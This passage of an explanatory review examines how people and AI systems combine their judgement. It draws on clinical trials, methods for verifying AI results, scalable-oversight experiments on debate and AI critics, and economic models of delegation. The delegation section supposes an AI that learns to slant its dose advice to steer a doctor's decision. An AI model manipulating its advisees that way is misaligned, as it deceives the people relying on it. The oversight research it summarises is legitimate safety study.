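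The trials described so far all used written cases or questions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Half of them received automatic comments from a language model as they wrote their notes. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

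The AI did improve the written diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which it had issued its most serious type of warning and rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. This looks like the resistance to good advice seen in the kidney trial, but the clinicians, unlike the experts, had met the patients, and some may have had good reasons that they never wrote down.

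### Human-computer chess teams

In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in a chess match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers prevented the tactical mistakes that had separated the two players, much as the language models in ChatBench narrowed the differences between people.

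A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs running several programs at once won, finishing ahead of teams with grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to a better way of working with the machines. The result suggests that skill with computers can matter more than skill at chess, though a single tournament is weak evidence.

Chess programs of that period were close in strength to the best human players, but they have since become far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs freely, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A human partner therefore has little room to improve the results, and it is hard to tell whether one still does.

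### The size of the gap and private information

The next table orders ten results by the AI's lead over people working alone. The GPT-4 diagnosis figures are median scores, and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Source | Human alone | AI alone | AI's lead (points) | Together | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | −8 | 90% | Yes |
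| Book reviews | Riedl and Weidmann | 87.7% | 84.0% | −3.7 | 91.2% | Yes |
| Beer reviews | Riedl and Weidmann | 81.5% | 84.0% | 2.5 | 88.9% | Yes |
| Photographs, human delegating | Fügener and colleagues | 71.7% | 77.0% | 5.3 | 74.0% | No |
| Logic questions | Riedl and Weidmann | 58.2% | 65.0% | 6.8 | 69.3% | Yes |
| AI's least certain questions | Xu and colleagues | 28.4% | 37.7% | 9.3 | 38.3% | Barely |
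| Skin diseases | Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 16.7 | 82.6% | No |
| Hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 18 | 69% | No |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 74% | 92% | 18 | 76% | No |
| Kidney cases | Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 39.9 | 57.5% | No |

When the AI was behind or less than 7 points ahead, the pair did better than either partner alone in every case except the one where people had to delegate without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was more than 10 points ahead, the pair never did. These ten results are not a random sample, and a gap of 10 points means different things on an easy test and a hard one. But they match the pooled experiments, and the rheumatology students are the only clear exception among the trials described here.

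None of the people in the table had information about the case that was unavailable to the AI. The clearest test of what such information can do is the earlier experiment on house prices. People who had seen a photograph of the house improved the AI's estimates, even though its average error was 19% smaller than theirs. But the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI did not become significantly more accurate on average with its advice, although they could sometimes see a clinical history that it lacked.

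Experiments that test for complementarity tend to leave out private information because researchers need a score for the AI alone. The easiest way to get one is to put the whole case in writing, as in the kidney trial, but then both partners have the same evidence. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians could examine and question their patients, but the trial had no group that the AI treated alone. Experiments with an AI-only score therefore probably underestimate what people can add when much of the evidence never reaches the AI.

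## Checking work one could not have done

In most of the experiments so far, people who could not solve a problem had no good way to tell whether the AI had solved it. But for some tasks, checking an answer takes far less skill and effort than finding it, so a person can decide well even when the AI is much more skilled.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

In 1991 RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of secret primes. One of them, RSA-260, has 260 digits and two prime factors. Eric Lu found the factors on 3 September 2026, and the larger one appears in full in Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking an encryption key of this length is about as hard as guessing one of 2⁷⁴ possible keys, or roughly 2 × 10²². Checking Lu's answer takes one multiplication. The method taught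 in schools requires 16,900 single-digit multiplications to multiply two 130-digit numbers. At five seconds each, a person could finish in three working days, and a computer needs a tiny fraction of a second.

Lu at first gave very few details of his method, as Scientific American reported, but nobody needed them to check the result. Multiplying the factors would confirm it just as well if they had come from an AI system or a lucky guess. Easy checking therefore makes even an unreliable source useful. If an AI's attempts are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including a right answer, and checking will identify it.

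AI's refutation of the Jacobian conjecture is a more impressive example. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one, so two different inputs can never give the same output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026 and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it.

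The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the map on his blog the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers into three others, and its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of the three output numbers, for instance, is

2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃,

which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Anyone who can do school algebra can check the other outputs in the same way, and the determinant takes only a little longer.

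Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao counts 1,299 equations that must all hold for the determinant of such a map to be constant. A general polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials give only 360 to adjust, far too few to expect a solution. He concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

People could confirm the counterexample within a day, but understanding it took more work. Tao's explanation starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three inputs share an output. But he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one crucial step. The masters who lost to Thompson's chess table also wanted reasons and had none. Unlike the people checking the counterexample, they had no quick way to confirm that the table's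 moves were best.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A human reader has no such shortcut for a long proof, but a computer can check it if the author writes every step in a formal language. The program Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. Ramos and colleagues used a similar program, Isabelle, to check the Jacobian counterexample, and others had published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement.

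With a proof checker such as Lean, a person can rely on a proof without reading it, but still has to read the statement it proves. Suppose someone formalising the Jacobian conjecture requires the determinant to be a non-zero polynomial instead of a non-zero constant. The map that squares a number is then a counterexample, because its derivative, 2*x*, is a non-zero polynomial, but the map sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so it has no inverse. Lean would correctly accept this refutation, but it refutes a misstated version that nobody believed, not the conjecture itself.

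Some of these traps come from the language itself. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who doesn't know this can misread a correct theorem. Reading a statement takes much less expertise than finding its proof, but it still takes some. A theorem in a new field may rest on dozens of definitions, each of which has to be checked.

The same principle seems to hold in ordinary work. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) reviews studies of how AI affects productivity and concludes that non-experts gain relatively more on tasks where they can judge the quality of the output.

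### Advice whose quality shows late or never

Most advice can't be tested quickly. If an AI system gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law, people have to wait for the vote to check the forecast, and a single vote can't show whether 70% was a better estimate than 80%. It takes around 80 similar forecasts to tell the two apart.

Treatment plans are harder to check because a doctor sees how the patient did on one treatment but not how she would have done on another. Hospitals can compare groups of patients instead, but even the large trial in Kenyan clinics could not establish whether the AI prevented treatment failures. A government that follows an AI's advice on pensions will see only one outcome, decades later, after much else has changed.

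People can check parts of advice they could not have produced themselves. A doctor can look up whether a dose is safe and whether a cited trial exists. These checks catch some bad plans, but a plan can pass all of them and still be worse than the alternative.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

Developers face this problem when they train AI systems, because they rely on people to rate the systems' answers. If the raters can't recognise a wrong answer, training may reward answers that merely look good. Researchers working on amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, study how AI can help people judge the work of systems that may be better at the task than they are.

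*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study in which people and a specially trained AI rater judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's AI model. Both could search the web. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals and 80.6% for the majority view of several people.

The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Handing these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because these sentences make up only 15% of the set.

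The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Most did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Showing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and people did no worse than without help when the verdict was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since people can check a quotation against the sentence.

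Handing the uncertain sentences to people with this help, and taking their majority vote, gave 91.3% accuracy. Part of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice, because the group with help worked later and could have included people who had done the task before. In a third round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, and handing sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy. In that round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those with no help.

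Results on a wider range of tasks are more discouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended the work of Xu and colleagues to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people answered 62.5% correctly by majority vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0%.

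The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Help | People's accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three possible answers | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points |
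| Question split into parts | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first kind of help and 64.5% with the second, but people became much less useful as a check on the model. Their accuracy in judging detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and 84.9% with the second. On the questions about lying, people who chose from a list of answers picked the right one only 11% of the time when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right.

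Shi and colleagues caution that the groups with and without help may have differed in other ways. The assistants also had no web search for factual questions, which may have made their suggestions worse. Even when the best rule for each of 260 combinations of data and method was used to choose between the human and AI answers afterward, the result was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better partner alone.

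People may contribute more by checking criticisms than by looking for errors themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes AI critics that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. Once a critic has identified a line and described the suspected bug, a programmer only has to check that claim.

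### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach, called debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. The debaters are meant to expose each other's errors, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

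Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on what the judge lacked. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. It gave little or no advantage when the judge had the same information but less skill at judging the arguments.

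When an AI consultant chose which answer to argue for, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Debate made judges slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the wrong side half the time, changed accuracy little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

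The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. People began below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to show that accuracy after a debate was above 50% or higher than after a consultancy. Debate seems to have corrected misconceptions without making people good judges of the subject. Their confidence was still a useful guide to whether they were right. In this experiment and another that used the same debates, 75% of the people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right.

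Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same research. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why some judges benefit and others don't. In its experiments, one AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second AI could agree or object, and a weaker AI judged the solution. Compared with consultancy, debate improved judgement in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

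Criticism helped only when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A good critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can then work through that input. A single criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. However, these results come from only five pairings, and code and puzzles have definite answers, which many kinds of advice lack.

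### What happens as the gap grows

A wider expertise gap can make a critic more useful, because the critic knows more that the judge does not, but it can also leave the judge unable to check what the critic says. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) finds that having two advisers settle their differences step by step, instead of arguing, raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. This may be because stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself.

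Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the judge has rating *G* and the debater arguing for the wrong answer has rating *H*, the judge succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The researchers compared these debate ratings with ratings of the models' general ability. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging because it means that progress would help judges more than dishonest debaters. On another set of questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

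Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. They put the chance of success with debate at 51.7% for a gap of 400 points in general ability, which is enough for the stronger side to win about ten games in eleven. That chance falls further when the final system is stronger. The calculation assumes that the debaters oppose each other and that the measured trends continue for untested models.

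### Paying people to check

Someone who can check an answer may still not bother, particularly if the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI failures become rarer. An employer may then prefer to delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

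Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. A simplified version of their model shows how it works. An AI is wrong with probability *p*. A worker can check its answer, which takes effort worth *c* and corrects a share *q* of its errors. The employer can't see whether the worker checked, only whether the final answer was right, and pays *R* for each right answer. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by *pq*, so the worker will do it only if

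*R* ≥ *c* / (*pq*).

Suppose checking a scan takes £2 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and each remaining error costs the clinic £1,000. The costs in the table are averages per scan and include pay and errors.

| AI error rate | Smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £25 | £44.50 | £100 |
| 5% | £50 | £59.50 | £50 |
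| 1% | £250 | £251.50 | £10 |
| 0.1% | £2,500 | £2,499.70 | £1 |

At a 10% error rate, the clinic should pay for checking. At 5%, accepting the errors is cheaper, but it costs the clinic £50, compared with £44.50 for the less accurate AI. At 1%, checking would take £2 worth of effort and prevent £8 worth of errors, but the clinic would have to pay about £250 for it. Nearly all of that money would go to the worker for answers the AI got right. With these figures, checking is worth the effort whenever the error rate is above 0.25%, but paying for it saves the clinic money only above about 5.6%.

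Yin and colleagues prove that under simple rewards like this one, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complex schemes may slow the growth, but no scheme based only on the accuracy of the final answers can stop it.

Small differences between workers can also have large effects, as Vishnoi (2026) shows in a related model. Suppose the error rate is 10%, each error caught earns £25, and checking takes £2 of effort. A worker who catches 80% of errors breaks even by checking, while one who catches 79% would gain an average of £1.975 per check and so never checks.

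Yin and colleagues propose planting cases where the employer knows the AI's answer is wrong and paying a bonus for catching the errors. If 5% of scans are planted and the bonus is £50, checking earns the worker 0.05 × 0.8 × £50 = £2 per scan on average, however reliable the AI is. That is just enough to cover the effort, and the clinic no longer pays for the AI's own successes. But planted errors must look like real ones, and a hospital would have to make sure none affected a patient's treatment.

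Other remedies direct people's attention to where it is most useful. Bastani and Cachon's research favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses aimed at cases where human judgement should add most improved joint performance, though people found the work more demanding and finished fewer tasks.

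The model leaves out motives other than pay. A doctor who gives full weight to the harm an error does to others will check whenever checking is worth the effort, even without a bonus. But even this doctor should stop checking once errors are rare enough, and nobody can easily tell a 0.3% error rate from a 0.2% one at work.

There is some direct evidence that people respond to an AI's apparent reliability. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but also gave the predictions too little weight. People can therefore check less because of an AI's advice and still not benefit fully from it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a similar problem among recruiters, where a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions because people stop paying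 attention.

### Keeping the skill to check

People who stop checking may in time lose the ability to do it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people keep their skill by diagnosing the AI's failures. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ how much a person learns from a failure, and γ how fast skill fades. To keep skill constant, people have to work on at least a share

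*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

of the cases themselves. If γ is a hundredth of φ, this share is 9% when the AI fails one time in ten, 50% when it fails one time in 100, and 91% when it fails one time in 1,000. The better the AI, the more of its work people would have to do just to stay in practice.

These shares depend on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paradox disappears if checking a right answer teaches as much as diagnosing a wrong one, and becomes milder if it teaches nearly as much. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer gets practice whether or not the AI is right. A hospital could also collect past failures for training, much as Yin and colleagues suggest for planted cases.

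Experiments partly support the worry about lost skill, but they often measure something slightly different. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a study in which people who had used AI skipped problems at about twice the rate of a control group, although wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers attributed this to a change in how much effort people thought a task should take. That is a loss of persistence, which may return sooner than a lost skill. In other research, people who wrote with ChatGPT's help were worse at recalling their own arguments, which suggests they had learned less from writing.

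Some evidence points in the other direction. The fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues became more accurate over the three rounds, although some had AI help in between. Professional Go players also improved after strong programs appeared. But Go players still have to play their own games, while a doctor who always has the system available has less reason to learn.

### When a whole field stops learning

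Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider what happens if many people learn less at once. In their economic model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. Effort to learn produces some of each. A doctor who investigates an odd symptom learns about her patient and a little about the disease, and other doctors can later use what she learned about the disease.

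When AI advises a doctor on a particular case, she puts less effort into studying it herself. This is reasonable for her because she still makes a better decision than before. But she doesn't take into account that other doctors will have less to learn from. As general knowledge declines, studying individual cases becomes less rewarding, so people study even less.

An example with invented figures shows how this can reach a tipping point. Suppose a tenth of a field's shared knowledge, *K*, goes out of date each year, and doctors who study replace it, keeping *K* at 1. An AI provides a share *a* of the benefit that studying would bring to the individual patient, so studying adds only (1 − *a*) × *K*, and the effort it takes is 0.3 on the same scale.

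At *a* = 0.5, the benefit of studying is 0.5, so doctors study. But if a crisis pushed *K*, the shared knowledge, below 0.6, the benefit would drop below 0.3, nobody would study, and *K* would keep falling. At *a* = 0.6, a smaller shock is enough, because doctors stop studying once *K* is below 0.75. Once *a* is above 0.7, they stop studying even when *K* is 1, and after 20 years only 12% of the shared knowledge is left.

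The full model has the same features. More accurate AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to collapse, and beyond some level of accuracy all of them do. So as the AI becomes more accurate, people's welfare can rise at first and then fall.

Collapse happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. In the invented example they stop altogether, which is the extreme case. Doctors who study out of curiosity, or because an examination requires it, would cut their effort much less. General and particular knowledge must also be hard to separate. Otherwise, people could leave individual cases to the AI and concentrate on adding to shared knowledge.

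Better sharing of what people learn always helps in this model. If it doubled the knowledge that the same amount of study sustains, the benefit of studying at *a* = 0.8 would be 0.4, and doctors would keep studying. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that deliberately making AI advice less precise can prevent collapse. Unlike better sharing, this would mean giving worse advice to patients who need the best advice today, which would be hard to defend to them.

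AI can also add to general knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, knowledge no longer falls to zero if AI generates data without human effort, though it can still settle at a low level if those data are an imperfect substitute for what people learn. They wrote in February 2026, before the Jacobian counterexample. In mathematics, AI itself now adds a great deal of new knowledge.

The evidence so far mostly concerns the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow since they began using AI, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies show that people contribute less to shared sources, but not that programmers know less than before or have become worse at spotting an AI's mistakes.

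## Who should make the decision

A hospital with doctors and an AI system can organise a decision in four ways. The doctor can decide alone, the AI can decide alone, the AI can advise the doctor, or the hospital can send some cases to the doctor and the rest to the AI. Managers faced much the same choice with human experts long before AI, and economists have modelled it.

### Formal and real authority

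*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. If a subordinate knows much more than his boss and wants roughly the same thing, she will approve whatever he proposes, so he has real authority even though she has the right to overrule him.

In their model, the boss and the subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each learns everything or nothing, and anyone who has learned nothing knows it. The best project is worth *B* to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

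*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if she keeps formal authority, and

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if she hands it over.

The main reason to hand over formal authority is to motivate the subordinate. He has less reason to look for good projects if he expects the boss to overrule him, so delegation raises *e*. This reason does not seem to apply to an AI system, which runs the same calculation whoever has the final say. If *E* and *e* are fixed, keeping formal authority is worth *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, which is never negative.

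The doctor's right to overrule the AI may be worth very little, though. Suppose the doctor knows the best treatment in 5% of cases, the AI identifies the treatment that best meets its objective in 95%, and α is 0.9. The AI then has real authority in about 90% of cases, and the right to overrule it adds less than half a percent of *B*. The doctor gets even this gain only if she can tell when she knows better. If she rejects a good recommendation and the patient gets no benefit, she loses 0.9*B*, so one such mistake in 190 decisions cancels the gain. Doctors in the kidney trial made such mistakes much more often.

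Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle option, in which the subordinate acts without approval but the boss can reverse the decision. Reversing it involves some loss, so she will do so only when the mistake is serious. This could work for an AI that books follow-up scans, which a doctor can cancel, but not for one that decides on operations.

### Taking advice or handing over the decision

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares a boss who delegates a decision to a better-informed expert with one who asks the expert for advice and then decides herself. Dessein finds that the boss does better to delegate, as long as her aims and the expert's don't differ too much relative to her uncertainty. An expert with different aims has a reason to slant the advice. The boss knows this and discounts it, so much of the expert's information is lost.

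In a standard example, the right dose of a drug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. An AI knows the right dose exactly, but its training makes it aim 10 mg too high, and the doctor knows this. If the AI decides, the dose is always 10 mg too high. Suppose instead that the AI advises the doctor and has learned to say whatever brings her decision closest to its own aim. If she subtracted 10 mg from its figure, it would add 20 mg to the right dose, and if she subtracted 20, it would add 30, so she can't learn the right dose from a precise figure.

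Vague advice can still work. The AI can truthfully say whether the right dose is above or below 30 mg, and the doctor then gives the middle of that range, 65 mg or 15 mg. When the right dose is exactly 30 mg, the AI aims for 40 mg, which is equally far from 15 mg and 65 mg, so it gains nothing by misleading her. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) with the most informative advice possible.

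| AI aims too high by | AI decides | Doctor decides with advice | Doctor decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 5 mg | 12.6 mg | 28.9 mg |
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 17.6 mg | 28.9 mg |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 24.7 mg | 28.9 mg |
| 30 mg | 30 mg | 28.9 mg | 28.9 mg |

Here the AI should decide unless its aim is off by more than about 29 mg. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. That counts against the popular compromise of letting the AI decide but allowing a person to block it.

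*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes an exception. For some degrees of conflict, taking an expert's advice works better than delegating the decision to the expert, if the advice passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias. The intermediary's filtering gives the expert less reason to distort the advice. A hospital might get a similar effect by having a second AI with the opposite bias summarise the first one's advice.

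The argument for delegation depends on the expert adapting its advice to the listener. A simple prediction tool that always reports a dose 10 mg too high doesn't do this. The doctor can therefore subtract 10 mg and get the right dose, which is better than letting the tool decide. So Dessein's result applies to AI systems that have learned to influence their users. A chatbot could learn to do this if its developers rewarded it whenever users accepted its advice.

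### When the AI's aims are uncertain

The doctor can correct a bias only if she knows what it is. If the AI's dose is equally likely to be 10 mg too high or 10 mg too low, she can't tell which way to adjust it. She should usually still follow it, since an error of 10 mg is much smaller than her own.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies delegation to an expert whose beliefs and values are both uncertain. The conditions for being willing to delegate every possible decision are so demanding that few people could say their doctor meets them, let alone an AI. Even if the two share the same values, the person delegating needs what philosophers call total trust, which means that whenever she learns that the expert expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* too. If their values may differ, she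 must also expect that she would come to agree with the expert's preferences between actions if she learned exactly what it believes and values.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. She opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her aims, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes she would want closed and the reverse. This brings her average down to 1.92. His information is worth 0.33 to her and his misalignment costs her 0.42, so she should decide for herself, but only just. (The paper's own score puts Bob much further behind because its total leaves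 out two of his gains.)

An expert may also have options that the other person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those plus two better ones. The average value of a box is 0.67 for her and 1.90 for him, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept 1.20 each time. Similarly, an AI that has searched every published trial may find a treatment that a doctor would not have considered.

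Reach can also make misalignment more dangerous, because some of the extra options may be terrible. A hospital can limit the danger by setting a maximum dose or a list of permitted treatments. It can also learn from experience how well an AI decides, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that trial and error is less suitable when a single mistake could be disastrous.

### Sorting cases between people and AI

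In their work on fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues show that under one assumption, a designer can decide which cases to automate from a single curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the probability that a person answers correctly after the AI has put the chance of "yes" at *x*. The designer doesn't need a full account of how people use advice and how much effort they make.

If the AI is calibrated, its own accuracy on such cases is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide a case when

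*V*(*x*) < max {*x*, 1 − *x*},

and a person should decide it otherwise. The shape of the curve also shows what to tell people about the cases they decide. If it bends upwards, they do better on average when they see exact probabilities. If parts of it bend downwards, it can be better to give them only a rough figure, for instance because exact ones make them stop trying.

The researchers estimated the curve by having 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without internet access. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate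 was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

In a second stage, 2,000 people worked under five arrangements. The table adds the score for the AI deciding everything.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
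| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its help | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI did better than giving them all to either one. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's probabilities added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Even a statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached only 75.3%. Nearly all the benefit of using both came from dividing the work rather than from judging cases together.

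People did badly on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI its proper weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but trust outside advice less.

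The curve describes people, so the researchers can combine it with a newer AI's probabilities to predict the best arrangement without another experiment. They do this for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access in the August 2026 version of their paper.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best way of sorting the statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
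| Share of statements that people decide when sorted | 45.5% | 13.9% |

(The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they are predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements.) With Sol, people would still decide one statement in seven, but on most of those they would be only slightly more accurate than Sol, so sorting adds only about 0.3 points. Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

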